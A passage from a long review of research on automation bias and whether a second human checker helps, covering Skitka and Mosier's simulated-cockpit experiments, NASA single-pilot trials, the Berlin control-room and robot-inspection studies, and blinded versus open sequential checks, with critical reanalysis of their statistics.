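The miss rates used so far were invented. In the late 1990s Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, of San Francisco State University, measured real ones in experiments with NASA's Ames Research Center. One of these experiments is probably still the most direct comparison between people working alone and two-person crews using the same faulty aid. The researchers detected no advantage for the crews. This doesn't prove that a second person is no use against automation bias, though some later writers treat it as proof.

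### One person, with and without the aid

People who watch gauges for an hour will miss some readings even without a computer's help, so Skitka first had to find out how many errors the aid itself causes. Eighty students each completed eight flights in the simulated cockpit, each lasting a little over eight minutes. Half of them had the program that posts messages, and the other half had only the gauges and the map. The program failed to announce six of the 100 scored events, so both groups had to notice those six from the instruments.

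Students with the program missed 2.44 of the six on average. Students without it missed 0.18.

Skitka also gives these results as percentages, 65 percent correct with the program and 97 percent without it. The 97 is right, but the 65 should be 59, because students with the program missed 2.44 of the six events. The 65 may have come from another result, since students followed 3.92 of the program's six false messages, which is 65 percent. The overall score supports the lower figure. Students with the program scored 88.67 out of 100, which is the sum of their 83.03 correct responses to ordinary events, 3.56 to unannounced events and 2.08 to false messages.

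Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described this gap as a reason for "alarm bells of concern about modern cockpit design". But the students with the program gave more correct responses overall (88.67 against 83.68), because it helped them with ordinary events, which were far more common. Whether such an aid is worth having depends on how much worse the rare errors are than the common ones.

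The students underestimated the program's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82 percent of the time when it was right about 94 percent of the time. Even so, nine of the 39 students in this analysis followed all six false messages, and only one followed none.

Students who agreed afterwards that the program had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors (1 would be a perfect correlation). This suggests that students were already treating the program as a kind of colleague they could leave the work to. It doesn't prove this, because they answered the questions after the flights, and someone who has just followed the program for an hour may describe it that way whatever their reason for following it.

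### Adding a co-pilot

There was good reason to expect a co-pilot's presence to help, apart from adding a second person to spot errors. Psychologists have known since the 1890s that people often work faster around others, an effect called social facilitation. In a 1920 experiment that Skitka cites, 93 percent of participants did better on a word-association task when other people were present.

The usual explanation, proposed by the psychologist Robert Zajonc in 1965, is that the presence of others strengthens whatever a person is already inclined to do. Skitka reasoned that a co-pilot should make people more careful if they are already inclined to watch the screen carefully. But by the same logic, a co-pilot could also strengthen an inclination to follow the messages. Social loafing was another risk.

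Skitka recruited 144 students, of whom 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. The experimenters randomly chose one member of each pair to be the pilot, who did everything a solo operator did. The co-pilot learned the same tasks but shared only the monitoring. The experimenters also gave the co-pilot 75 two-digit multiplication problems to stand in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work.

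Each crew flew four flights, during which the program failed to announce six events and gave six false instructions. The students knew that both could happen.

Having a co-pilot made no significant difference to either omission or commission errors. Across all conditions, participants made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors. About half made at least one omission error, and almost 80 percent made two or more commission errors.

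The published version, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000), describes teams and solo performers as "equally likely" to make both kinds of error. *Check the box!* (2023), a study of AI in hiring, repeats this and concludes that team decision-making was not a suitable way to reduce automation bias. However, "equally likely" is a stronger claim than "not significantly different", and the co-pilots had very little say in the decisions.

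### Instructions, prompts and training

The same experiment also tested whether training, a cheaper remedy than hiring a second person, could reduce errors. A third of the crews (counting a solo operator as a crew of one) received normal training, in which the experimenters mentioned that crews could check the program's messages against the gauges and map. The experimenters told another third that they must check every message. They gave the rest the same order, explained automation bias and its two kinds of error, and advised them to watch the instruments even when no message appeared.

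In addition, half the crews in each group saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the program.

| Training | False instructions followed, out of six | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Told that they could verify | 3.84 | 1.61 |
| Told that they must verify | 3.31 | 2.12 |
| Told about automation bias, and that they must verify | 2.59 | 1.72 |

The on-screen prompt had no significant effect. This isn't very surprising, because the word appeared beside both right and wrong instructions, and most were right. A prompt that appears only beside doubtful instructions might work better, but the program would then have to detect when it was likely to be wrong.

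Telling people they must verify didn't significantly reduce errors either, although errors fell on average. Explaining the bias reduced commission errors by about a third compared with normal training, but these crews still followed 43 percent of the false instructions.

None of the training significantly reduced omission errors, even though the bias training covered them explicitly. One plausible reason is that when a message is missing, nothing prompts people to recall their training, the way a false message would.

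The benefit of the bias training is also less certain than Skitka's statistics suggest. She reports an F of 12.80 for the effect of training on commission errors. F compares the differences between groups with the variation inside them, and a value that high would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But the averages and standard deviations in the table, with 32 crews in each group, give an F of only about 3.8.

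With an F of 3.8, bias training still seems better than normal training. Its advantage over the plain order to verify is doubtful, because a gap of 0.72 errors between groups of this size would arise by chance more than one time in ten. So it is hard to tell whether the benefit came entirely from explaining the bias or partly from the order to verify.

### Why the crews may have done no better

Skitka reports averages for all participants combined but not separately for crews and solo operators, so the difference between them is unknown. We can still use the spread of the scores to estimate how large a difference the experiment would have detected.

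If the members of a pair had missed events independently, the formula m² from the engineers' case would have applied. To produce the overall average of 1.85 omission errors, solo operators would then have had to make about 2.6 and pairs about 1.1. With 48 solo operators and 48 pairs, Skitka would almost certainly have noticed a gap that large. The same is true of commission errors, where the figures would have been about 3.9 and 2.6. The students in a pair clearly did not make errors independently of each other.

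The experiment could easily have missed a smaller benefit. If solo operators made 2.1 omission errors and pairs made 1.6, the second person would be preventing about a quarter of the errors, which many organisations would pay for. An experiment of this size would fail to detect that difference about three times in four.

The experiment was even weaker at showing whether a co-pilot helps only in some conditions. Two crew sizes, three kinds of training and two displays made 12 combinations, with about eight crews in each. That is far too few to tell whether, for example, bias training works much better for pairs because they can remind each other of the problem.

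Also, the co-pilot could prevent an error only by telling the pilot that a message was false before the pilot reacted, because only the pilot pressed buttons. Pressing a button takes about a second, so the pilot might well have done it, and the error been counted, before the co-pilot had looked up from a multiplication problem, compared the message with the gauge and spoken.

The co-pilot had more time to prevent omission errors, because a needle that went into the red stayed there for ten seconds, long enough to notice it and speak up. If slow reactions were the only problem, pairs should at least have made fewer omission errors than people working alone. Any difference was too small to detect, which suggests that the co-pilots often weren't looking. They had a good excuse to do the arithmetic instead, because others could see how much of it was left but not how much monitoring they had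 done.

This can't be checked, because Skitka didn't record who looked at what or what the pairs said to each other. The score would have been the same whether the co-pilot never looked, looked and was fooled, or noticed the error but kept quiet.

Loafing would have had to be severe to explain the result by itself. People resisted about 46 percent of the false instructions. If a person working alone resists 46 percent and the members of a pair err independently, each member's resistance rate would have to fall by about 42 percent, to 27 percent, for the pair to do no better than one person. It seems more likely that several causes combined, such as the co-pilot being busy, being able only to speak, and finding the same messages convincing as the pilot did.

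Three further experiments tested whether people make these errors because they ignore the gauges or because they see them and believe the computer anyway. Skitka gave students written scenarios in which a computer and the ordinary instruments disagreed. In one, the student is a shift supervisor at a nuclear power plant. The computer reports that the reactor core is overheating and recommends an emergency shutdown, while the temperature and coolant gauges look normal. For half the students, the readings were reversed. Each student made 18 choices, with different figures for how reliable the computer and the gauges were and how dangerous a mistake would be.

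When the students could see both sources, they showed no general preference for the computer. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), they averaged 0.04 in the nuclear scenario, with similar results in the plane and car scenarios. They leaned towards the more reliable source. Skitka concludes that commission errors happen mainly because people don't look for contradicting evidence, rather than seeing it and dismissing it.

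This gives some support to the idea that a second person would help. A colleague would add little if people dismissed the gauges even after reading them, but if the problem is that nobody looks, a colleague who does look could prevent the error, provided that the pilot listens. However, written scenarios are an easy test because they state that the sources disagree and exactly how reliable each one is. A pilot in a cockpit has to discover both while doing something else.

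In the scenarios, students also preferred doing something to doing nothing. In the nuclear case, they tended to side with whichever source recommended the shutdown, especially if a mistake could release radioactivity. The false messages in the cockpit experiments mostly told people to press a button, which was easy and had no downside for them. A co-pilot arguing against a false message therefore has to argue for doing nothing, which seems harder than arguing for action.

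### Professional pilots

Students who have just met and are given a joystick and a sheet of multiplication problems do not represent an airline crew well. Mosier, Skitka, Dunbar and McDonnell therefore ran a parallel study with professional pilots in a NASA flight simulator, which they published in 2001 as *Aircrews and Automation Bias*.

Automation bias persisted in these crews, so experience and a qualified colleague don't make people immune to it. The best predictors of a crew's performance were its performance on a control leg of the flight and the importance of the event. The second predictor is mildly reassuring because it suggests that professional crews don't treat every event alike.

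The study of pilots, however, can't show whether a second pilot helps. As Skitka explains, the simulation used only two-person crews, with no equivalent group of pilots flying alone. Comparing the crews with single pilots from an earlier experiment wouldn't solve the problem, because any difference could be due to the pilots or the flights instead of the crew size. Cymek and colleagues cite the 2001 article as evidence that teams had no obvious advantage over individuals, but that comparison can only come from the study of students.

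In an earlier experiment of that kind, Mosier, Skitka, Heers and colleagues (1998) tested individual pilots who were used to flying with computer displays. They tried to make some of the pilots feel accountable for their performance, and this had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors.

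The researchers found this second pattern only when they went back over the data, and it may just mean that conscientious pilots both check more and describe themselves as accountable. Making people accountable does seem to work in some cases, since *Check the box!* cites another flight simulation in which responsibility for overall performance or accuracy reduced the bias. In a two-person crew, though, each pilot may feel less accountable because the other shares the responsibility.

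The individual pilots also tended to "remember" seeing evidence that had never been there. The same thing happened in the two-person crews after a false engine-fire warning. This makes asking a colleague whether they saw it too a less reliable check. A co-pilot who expects a burning engine to produce certain readings may sincerely report having seen them, and the pilot would then mistake a false memory for independent confirmation.

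Unlike Skitka's crew experiment, the later study *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit* (Jarvis, 2017) recorded where pilots looked, by tracking the eyes of 17 Boeing 737 crews in a simulator. When the autopilot was on, the pilots who were flying spent 78 percent less time looking at the attitude indicator, which shows whether the plane is level, and more time looking at the navigation display.

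The monitoring pilots also moved their attention to the navigation display. They looked at the attitude indicator 32 percent less, when ideally they would have watched it more to compensate. By then the two pilots were dividing their time between these instruments in almost the same way. Jarvis suggests that some accidents investigators attributed to poor monitoring may instead have been due to parallel monitoring, where both pilots watch the same thing and neither watches the rest.

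This study didn't include pilots flying alone either, so it doesn't measure how much protection a second pilot adds. It does show one way a second pilot can add very little even when neither pilot is lazy. Both can be busy looking at instruments the whole time and still leave the same one unwatched.

### Later comparisons with people working alone

Later experiments improved on parts of Skitka's design but also changed the task. Cymek and colleagues counted each person's checks in the simulated chemical plant. People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, while for pairs, an average of 125 were fully checked by at least one member. The difference was not statistically significant, and Cymek and colleagues concluded that the second person had not made the system more reliable.

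The same figures look better for pairs if you count the diagnoses that weren't fully checked. Solo operators left 32 without a full check and pairs left 19, or 40 percent fewer. With only 36 participants, this difference may be due to chance, but it may also be real and useful. The pairs' lead was largest at the beginning and had mostly disappeared after about eight minutes, partly because solo operators improved with practice. The program made no mistakes during the experiment, so these figures show how often people fully checked its diagnoses, not how many errors they caught.

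The two experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* did include failures for people to find. Pairs again did no better than people working alone when their members expected only a team evaluation, but they did have an advantage when members expected individual feedback. Skitka's result is therefore hard to treat as a general fact about crews, since a single change in what people expected altered the outcome.

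A later experiment with airline pilots made the comparison that the 2001 study lacked. Kramer, Etherington and colleagues, in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, describe one part of a joint study by NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration. Thirty-six pilots from five airlines flew a realistic Boeing 737-800 simulator from Denver to Albuquerque, sometimes in a normal two-person crew and sometimes alone. In a third arrangement, one pilot rested, unable to see or hear the cockpit, and returned two minutes after the other was alerted to a problem.

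In this part of the study, one of the plane's hydraulic systems leaked until it failed. There were six runs with each crew arrangement. Two-pilot crews took 0.9 minutes on average to start the correct checklist, and single pilots took roughly three times as long. The time they needed to finish it did not differ significantly. Everyone landed safely, but two of the six single pilots and one of the crews with a resting pilot missed a checklist item, while none of the two-pilot crews did.

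Two pilots flying alone also lost track of what the plane was doing. One meant to hold his altitude but had selected a different autopilot mode, and the plane dropped almost 2,000 feet in 20 seconds before he realised. The other was working through the checklists when the plane began its planned descent by itself, which he had not expected. It lost 12,000 feet over almost ten minutes before he switched the working autopilot back on. He said afterwards that he "had nobody to fly the airplane or monitor the systems".

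A second pilot ought to catch slips like these, and no two-pilot crew made one, but there were only two slips in total. If crew size made no difference and the slips occurred at random among the 12 runs with one or two pilots, both would occur in single-pilot runs 23 percent of the time.

The leak is also a different kind of test from a false message. The warning lights were correct, and the difficulty was dealing with the problem while flying the plane. A second pilot helps with that by taking over half the work, whereas Skitka's co-pilot took over none of it and could help only by noticing things. Skitka also added a person to a job that one person could do, while NASA removed a person from a cockpit designed for two. Both experiments could be right if a second person is very valuable for sharing the work but much less so for catching the computer's mistakes.

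The wider NASA study reached similar conclusions about workload, according to *Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018). Two-pilot crews followed checklists more consistently and accurately across the various failures and stayed closer to the flight path. Single pilots with too much to do dropped tasks, which led to mistakes and omissions. The pilots rated flying alone as unacceptable even when nothing went wrong, although they have an obvious interest in keeping two jobs in the cockpit.

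Some of the other failures in the study gave no warning at first, which makes them much closer to Skitka's omission errors. Pilots' responses to these failures could show whether two professionals notice a silent failure more often than one does. Werfelman reports that pilots made errors in every arrangement, but the researchers had not finished analysing those errors when they published their main report in 2017.

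## Do people check less when someone else is checking too?

Skitka's co-pilots may have relaxed because the pilot was watching the gauges too, but nobody recorded where they looked. Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin have since run experiments that record each check by hiding every reading until the participant clicks on it. Participants checked less when they thought a partner was checking too. In one study they made about a quarter fewer checks, and in another they found a quarter fewer failures. It is less clear whether two people who each check less still catch more than one person alone.

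### Loafing and diffusion of responsibility

In 1913 Ringelmann reported that people pull less hard on a rope when they pull together. They pulled 7 percent below their ability in pairs, 15 percent below in threes and 51 percent below in groups of eight, according to *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (Bertović, 2016), a dissertation on how inspectors look for defects in industrial components.

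Some of this loss could come from bad timing, since people who pull at different moments waste force. In 1974 Ingham and colleagues removed that explanation by having people pull alone while believing that others were pulling with them, and they still pulled less hard. Latane, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, found a similar drop when people clapped and shouted in groups, beyond what poor coordination could explain, and called it social loafing.

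Loafing is a behaviour, while diffusion of responsibility is a feeling. LibreTexts' *Social Loafing*, a textbook chapter, describes diffusion of responsibility as one reason people loaf, but each can occur without the other. An operator may feel fully responsible for a chemical plant and still skip a check because she is confident that her partner has done it. Her partner may check everything, notice a wrong message and say nothing because he assumes she will report it. A record of their clicks would show that she skipped a check, but not that he failed to report the message.

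LibreTexts notes that people loaf less if each has a specific task or is accountable for their own work. Giving two checkers separate tasks would leave no one to catch what either missed, so holding each accountable for their own work is more promising.

A little loafing also matters more in checking than in pulling. Two people who each lose 7 percent of their strength still pull 1.86 times as hard as one person working alone at full strength. But if two checkers are both very good at the job alone, a similar drop in each can cancel the whole gain from adding the second.

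### Why a conscientious person might skip a check

Karau and Williams proposed one of the most influential explanations of loafing in 1993. As Bertović summarises, people work hard if they expect effort to improve their performance, expect good performance to lead to some outcome, and care about that outcome. In a group, the second condition has three parts. People have to expect their own performance to affect the group's performance, the group's performance to affect what the group gets, and what the group gets to affect them.

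An operator who shares the job of checking a program's diagnoses may doubt that her own checks matter, for three reasons. Her check makes no difference to the team if her partner makes it too. If the program is nearly always right, the results will probably be good even if nobody checks. And if managers look only at the team's results, they can't tell whether she checked anything. She could care a lot about safety and still decide that her time is better spent on something else.

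Karau and Williams also combined the results of many earlier experiments in a meta-analysis. They found loafing among men and women and in different cultures, though it was somewhat weaker among women and in Eastern cultures. People also loafed when the other group members were imaginary. This is reassuring for the Berlin experiments, which relied partly on telling people that they had a partner.

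Other research that Bertović reviews suggests that people loaf less when others can identify their contribution, when they think they have something unique to offer, and when they expect a co-worker to do badly. A redundant check is close to the worst case on all three, because a shared result hides who did what, the second person repeats the first one's work by design, and the organisation has presumably chosen competent people. The main factor that counts against loafing here is the importance of the outcome.

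Identifying individuals may not be the only remedy for loafing. In *Social loafing and group evaluation*, Harkins and Szymanski (1989) ran two experiments, one where people tried to be as accurate as possible and one where they tried to produce as much as possible. The loafing disappeared when the researchers gave the group a standard for judging its own performance. This line of research included visual vigilance tasks, where people watch a screen for signals, which is quite close to watching gauges.

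This is a little surprising if people loaf only because nobody can see what they personally did, since a group standard doesn't reveal that. Perhaps people also loaf because a group score means nothing to them until they know what a good score is. A control room could test this by telling each pair how many diagnoses a careful pair checks per shift, without tracking individuals. It would have to count checks rather than errors caught, because an aid that almost never fails gives most pairs no errors to catch.

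### Working harder to cover for a weak partner

People sometimes do the opposite of loafing. Williams and Karau (1991), in *Social loafing and social compensation the effects of expectations of co-worker performance*, tested for social compensation, in which people work harder in a group than alone when the task matters to them and they expect their co-workers to do it poorly. This fits the same theory, because if your partner is likely to miss the error, whether the team catches it depends on your own check.

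Bertović lists several possible motives. People may want to protect their partner from a bad evaluation, or see the group's success as a reflection on themselves. They may also feel they have little to lose, since they can take some credit if the group does well and blame the partner if it does badly.

Marold tested both effects in 2011 with people monitoring an automated system. Some participants worked alone, and others believed they had a partner. Marold told some of the second group that their partner was motivated to do well, others that their partner might loaf, and the rest nothing about their partner's motivation. According to Bertović, participants who were told nothing, or were told their partner was motivated, put in less effort than people working alone. Those who expected their partner to loaf worked harder to compensate.

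A colleague's good reputation can make them less useful as a backup, because it encourages the other person to relax. Telling checkers how often good colleagues miss errors would give them a reason to look for themselves, for example if they learned that a competent partner still misses one in five. This would be more honest than telling everyone that their colleagues are lazy, which might briefly make both members of a pair work harder but would be a bad idea.

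Compensation also depends on judging the partner accurately. If an experienced operator is tired or distracted and his colleague doesn't realise it, she has no reason to work harder, and she feels safe even though the pair is more likely to miss errors.

### The Berlin control-room experiments

Domeinski, Wagner, Schoebel and Manzey published the first of these experiments in 2007. According to Cymek and colleagues, people who believed a crewmate shared the monitoring made significantly fewer checks and were at greater risk of omission errors than people who believed they were on their own.

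Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, divided 46 people into three groups. One group worked alone. Another learned that a crewmate would do the same monitoring in parallel. The third learned this too, and that the researchers would track each member's monitoring and report it to them afterwards. People who had a crewmate but expected no feedback checked less than both other groups, and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure. Expecting feedback reduced the effect of having a crewmate.

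Both experiments show that people check less when someone else is checking too, but neither compared a pair's combined work with one person's. Cymek and colleagues explain that this comparison would have been difficult because people working alone already checked nearly everything. If one person checks 97 percent of the diagnoses, a pair can check at most three percentage points more.

Cymek and colleagues therefore designed their 2016 experiment to compare pairs with individuals as well. They gave 36 people, 35 of them students, three jobs in the simulated chemical plant. In the first, participants calculated how much of each chemical to order, with ten seconds for each calculation. In the second, they opened and closed valves in the right sequence to replace the fluid in a cooling system. In the third, they monitored the program that diagnosed the reaction chambers.

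Each diagnosis disappeared after five seconds unless the participant started to check it, and each click on a reading added three more seconds. Checking therefore took effort, while a participant could let a diagnosis pass by doing nothing. There were 144 diagnoses over about 48 minutes.

Paired participants shared only the monitoring. The researchers introduced them to each other and asked each to wait for the other to enter a network address, which made the link between their computers seem real. They also told participants that only the team's performance would count and that the computer wouldn't alert one member if the other caught an error.

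| | Full checks out of 144 | Diagnoses not fully checked |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112.28 | 31.7 |
| One member of a pair | 84.56 | 59.4 |
| The pair combined | 125.00 | 19.0 |
| Two independent people, each checking at the solo rate | about 137 | about 7 |

Paired participants loafed, making 25 percent fewer full checks than people working alone (first two rows). A difference this large would arise by chance only about 3 percent of the time. The gap grew during the session, partly because paired participants checked slightly less over time.

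The last row shows how much loafing reduced the pairs' checking. People working alone fully checked 78 percent of the diagnoses. If two people each did this independently, both would skip a given diagnosis with probability 0.22 × 0.22, or just under 5 percent, so at least one of them would check about 137 of the 144. That is about 25 more than one person working alone, but the real pairs checked only about 13 more, roughly half the expected gain.

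Because the pairs' lead over people working alone was not statistically significant (p = .18), the 2016 paper concludes in its summary that loafing can "fully compensate" for the gain from a second person. Its discussion section uses the more cautious "largely", but even that is hard to establish with so few people. Based on the published statistics, the pairs' true lead could plausibly be anywhere from about −6 to +31 checks, which includes both no benefit and the full 25 checks that two independent people would have added.

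The uncertainty is probably even greater, because the test seems to count each pair's combined score twice, since it has as many data points as participants. So the experiment gives fairly good evidence that individuals check less when they have a partner, but weak evidence about whether a pair is better than one person.

The experiment also could not show how many errors people would catch, because the program made none. The researchers wanted participants to trust it the way people trust very reliable systems at work.

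Paired participants were much less likely to agree that they were solely responsible for the monitoring, as expected, since the researchers had told them they shared it. But they reported about as much motivation as the people working alone. Either they didn't notice that they were making less effort or they didn't want to admit it, so a manager probably can't find out whether a second checker is loafing by asking them.

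Participants may also have checked less because they had two other jobs for which they had no backup. It would have been reasonable to spend less time on the one that somebody else was also doing. Cymek and colleagues recorded performance on the other jobs but did not report it. If paired participants ordered chemicals more accurately or replaced the coolant faster, they were moving their effort to where they thought it was needed more than they were slacking. The diagnoses still went unchecked, but the organisation would have gained better work on the other jobs.

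### What happened when the program failed

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* reports two experiments in which the program did make mistakes. Pairs did better than people working alone only if the pair's members expected individual feedback.

Paired participants who expected to be evaluated only as a team made significantly fewer checks and found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone. This drop was enough to cancel the gain from having a second person.

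If the members' misses were independent, a 25 percent drop in each member's detection rate would cancel the gain from adding a second person if a person working alone found about 89 percent of the failures. In a harder job, where a person working alone found only 70 percent, the pair would still find 77 percent.

The members who expected individual feedback checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures. This is encouraging because the remedy is so simple. The feedback was due only after the experiment, so the effect came from expecting it and not from learning to check better.

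If the promise of feedback had made members of the 2016 pairs check as often as people working alone, the number of diagnoses that neither member fully checked would have fallen from 19 to about seven.

However, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* split only the paired participants by whether they expected feedback. People working alone might also have checked more if they had expected it, so some of the pairs' advantage may have come from the feedback rather than the second person. A manager choosing between one checker and two would want to compare them with feedback for both or for neither.

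Feedback is also easier to give in a laboratory, where the researchers know about every failure because they introduced it. In a real plant, nobody knows how many wrong diagnoses both operators missed. Managers could insert false diagnoses and see who catches them, or record how often each person opens the readings. Clicks are easier to record, but an experiment with a robot suggests that click records can fail to reveal the problem.

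### When the other checker is a robot

In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), also from the Technical University of Berlin, people looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Some worked in a team with a robotic arm called Panda, which had supposedly inspected the boards first and put red marks around the defects. The others inspected the same pictures without marks and believed Panda was working separately on different boards. Panda actually only moved a webcam from board to board, and the researchers supplied the marks.

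The pictures were blurred except inside a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of each board participants looked at and for how long. The 320 pictures contained 96 defects. The marks were correct for the first three quarters of the experiment, but in the last quarter five defects were unmarked, so a person working with the robot had to find them unaided.

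The results cover 42 students. Those working with the robot found an average of 3.30 of the five defects, missing 34 percent, while those working alone found 4.23, missing 15 percent.

Yet both groups uncovered nearly all of each board and spent about the same time on it, so their mouse movements showed no sign of loafing. Both groups also said they had tried hard and felt responsible for the task.

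*Lean back or lean in?* suggests that people working with the robot kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what they saw. Two earlier studies found something similar. In a 2012 study by Manzey and colleagues, people using an automated assistant opened the information that would have revealed an error, but missed the error and couldn't say afterwards what the information was. In a 2007 study by Sarter and colleagues, most pilots looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but didn't notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

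The evidence that the robot made a difference is weaker than it looks. The reported p-value of .029 appears to come from a one-sided test, which considers only a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about .06. The one-sided test is defensible because the researchers predicted the direction in advance, but five defects per person is little data.

The difference may also come from practice and expectation rather than teamwork. The people working alone had been finding unmarked defects throughout the experiment. Those with the robot had gone through 240 pictures without seeing any, so the robot group had less practice at finding them and less reason to expect them. This could have made them careless even if they thought of the marks as ordinary software output and not as a partner's work. To separate these explanations, an experiment would need a third group that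 sees the same marks but believes they come from a human colleague.

In an earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020), people filled gift bags with cotton balls, once alone and once with either a human or a robot partner. Neither kind of partner changed how many bags they filled or how many mistakes they made, though people with the robot tended to say they had put in less effort.

The robot still helped a lot overall. It marked 91 of the 96 defects. If participants left the correct marks in place, each human-robot pair found about 94, while people working alone found about 80 percent, or 77. Because participants with a robot were less attentive, they missed about one more defect in 96. But they were there to find the five defects that the robot missed, and they did that worse than people who had no help.

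### How far the results apply outside the laboratory

Nearly all of this research used students who had just learned the job and faced no real consequences if the simulated plant failed. This could exaggerate loafing. In Karau and Williams's account, effort depends on how much people value the outcome, and a pilot values a safe landing much more than a student values a good score in an experiment. Participants in the 2016 study were also told explicitly that one member's catch would count for both, which made loafing unusually easy to justify.

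The experiments could also understate loafing because the sessions were short and people who know they are being studied tend to be on their best behaviour. The robot study's researchers told Robohub, in *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, that people lose much more motivation in longer shifts, when the work is routine and they get little feedback. They want to test this with skilled workers in real workplaces.

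An older study supports their point about long shifts. In *Social loafing under fatigue*, 64 male students worked almost continuously for 20 hours without sleep. In the first experiment, their performance declined more over time when they worked in groups than when they worked individually. In the second, everyone worked in groups, and performance declined less when the researchers made each member's results public than when they announced only the group's result. This suggests that a second checker may be least reliable late in a long shift, when the first most needs a backup, and that individual feedback still helps then. But few workplaces keep people awake for 20 hours, and these students weren't supervising an automated system.

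The effect of the ban on talking is harder to judge. Two operators who can talk could agree on who checks what, remind each other to keep checking, or notice that one of them has stopped. They could also reassure each other that a diagnosis looks fine. Bertović cites a warning from Schöbel and Manzey that people go along with a colleague partly to avoid disapproval and partly because they assume the colleague knows better. A pair that talks might check more than the Berlin pairs did and still catch fewer errors, if one member persuades the other to ignore the readings.

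## Does it matter if the second checker knows the first result?

The paired operators in the Berlin control-room experiments worked at the same time and never saw what their partner had found. In many workplaces, the second person starts after the first has finished and receives the work with the first person's marks or signature on it. *Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018), a review of human checking for a British nuclear operator, lists this among the common reasons checks fail. The second person expects to find what the first one reported, and so misses the error.

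Knowing the first result can weaken the second check in two ways. The second checker may make less effort because the work seems done. Or she may try as hard as ever but be biased towards the first answer, so that she interprets an ambiguous detail the way her colleague did. Promising her individual feedback might increase her effort, but it wouldn't obviously reduce the bias.

Researchers also call an independent check "blinded". If the second checker can see the first result, the check is non-blinded, or open.

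### Less effort because the work seems done

Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, had people look for errors in a routine checking task and varied their position in the chain of checkers. According to the summary in Cymek (2024), *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, people who checked second spent less time and missed more errors when the first checker was highly reliable, but not when the first checker was less reliable. Conte and Jacobs concluded that a redundant system can make people feel more or less accountable, and that people who feel accountable work longer and more accurately.

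Bertović looked for the same effect in a simulated inspection of a copper component, where participants searched ultrasonic images for cracks and pores. People who expected a colleague to repeat their inspection tried as hard as people working alone. Some of those who inspected second learned that their predecessor was very experienced. Bertović expected them to relax, but they didn't, probably because the predecessor had found only 66 percent of the defects and they could see that some had been missed.

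Bertović found something similar with an automated aid for evaluating inspection data. Telling people that the aid was highly reliable didn't change how reliable they thought it was. They accepted some of its errors and rejected some of its correct results, which made their estimates of defect size worse. Anyone who sees an aid's result before inspecting the evidence is in effect a second checker who knows the first result.

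In 2022, Cymek and Manzey tested blinded and open checks in two experiments with a simulated chemical plant. Participants did three jobs at once, including checking the quality of chemical products. Some were solely responsible for the quality checks, and others were the first or second checker in a two-person team.

In the blinded experiment, the second checker didn't receive the first checker's ratings. Neither team member loafed, though Cymek and Manzey had expected both to. In the open experiment, the second checker received ratings from a partner who made almost no mistakes. According to *Lean back or lean in?*, these second checkers checked less and less often as the session went on, and they missed more of the defects their partner had overlooked than people working alone did. The first checkers kept up their effort, perhaps because they knew somebody would see their work.

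The 2016 study of parallel checking left open whether people who check less are moving their effort to other jobs. The second checkers here were not, since they did no more work on the job that was theirs alone. The open check still had some value, because in both experiments teams as a whole checked more products and found more defects than individuals did.

The blinded teams didn't loaf at all, which is a little odd because the pairs in the 2016 experiment did, and they couldn't see each other's results either. One possible reason is that the 2016 participants were checking a program that never made a mistake, so they had no evidence that their checks were needed. The chemical products in the 2022 experiments did have defects.

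Cymek then repeated the comparison without the competing jobs. Participants searched 320 images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E, which appeared 36 times among decoy letters and visual noise. A mouse-controlled tool tracked their search, as in the circuit-board experiment. About 20 people worked in each role. In the open experiment, those in the second position saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. Cymek had scripted these marks so that the first 27 targets were marked and the last nine were not.

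| | Blinded: targets found, out of nine | Open: targets found, out of the last nine | Open: seconds per image | Open: false alarms in 320 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 3.58 | 3.21 | 7.62 | 1.58 |
| First inspector | 4.47 | 4.00 | 8.89 | 3.84 |
| Second inspector | 4.10 | 3.05 | 7.02 | 0.42 |
| Pair combined | 6.38 | 6.06 | 16.04 | 4.28 |

The pairs in the blinded experiment showed no sign of loafing. They found 71 percent of the targets, compared with 40 percent for people working alone. Two people working at the solo rate, with independent misses, would have found about 64 percent, so the pairs got the full benefit predicted by the engineers' formula.

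In the open experiment, the second inspectors spent 21 percent less time on each image than the first inspectors. But they spent only 8 percent less than people working alone, a difference that could easily be chance, and they found about as many of the unmarked targets. The groups were small, though, so the experiment could have missed a moderate drop in effort. Cymek suggests that the second checkers in 2022 reduced their effort more because they had other tasks to do. If so, people are most likely to rely on an earlier result when they are busy.

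The result for open pairs is also less informative than it looks. Cymek combined the targets found by real first inspectors with those found by second inspectors who had seen the scripted marks. In a real team, the second inspector would have seen marks on about four of the last nine targets, along with a few wrong marks. After 80 images in a row without a mark, the second inspectors in the study may have suspected that something had changed. Unlike the other groups, they didn't search less thoroughly at that point.

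None of the scripted marks was wrong, either. A second inspector could overlook what the partner had overlooked, but never had to decide whether to overrule a wrong mark. We can therefore learn a lot from the experiment about inspectors' effort, but very little about how well they judge a partner's marks.

### A judgement pulled towards the first answer

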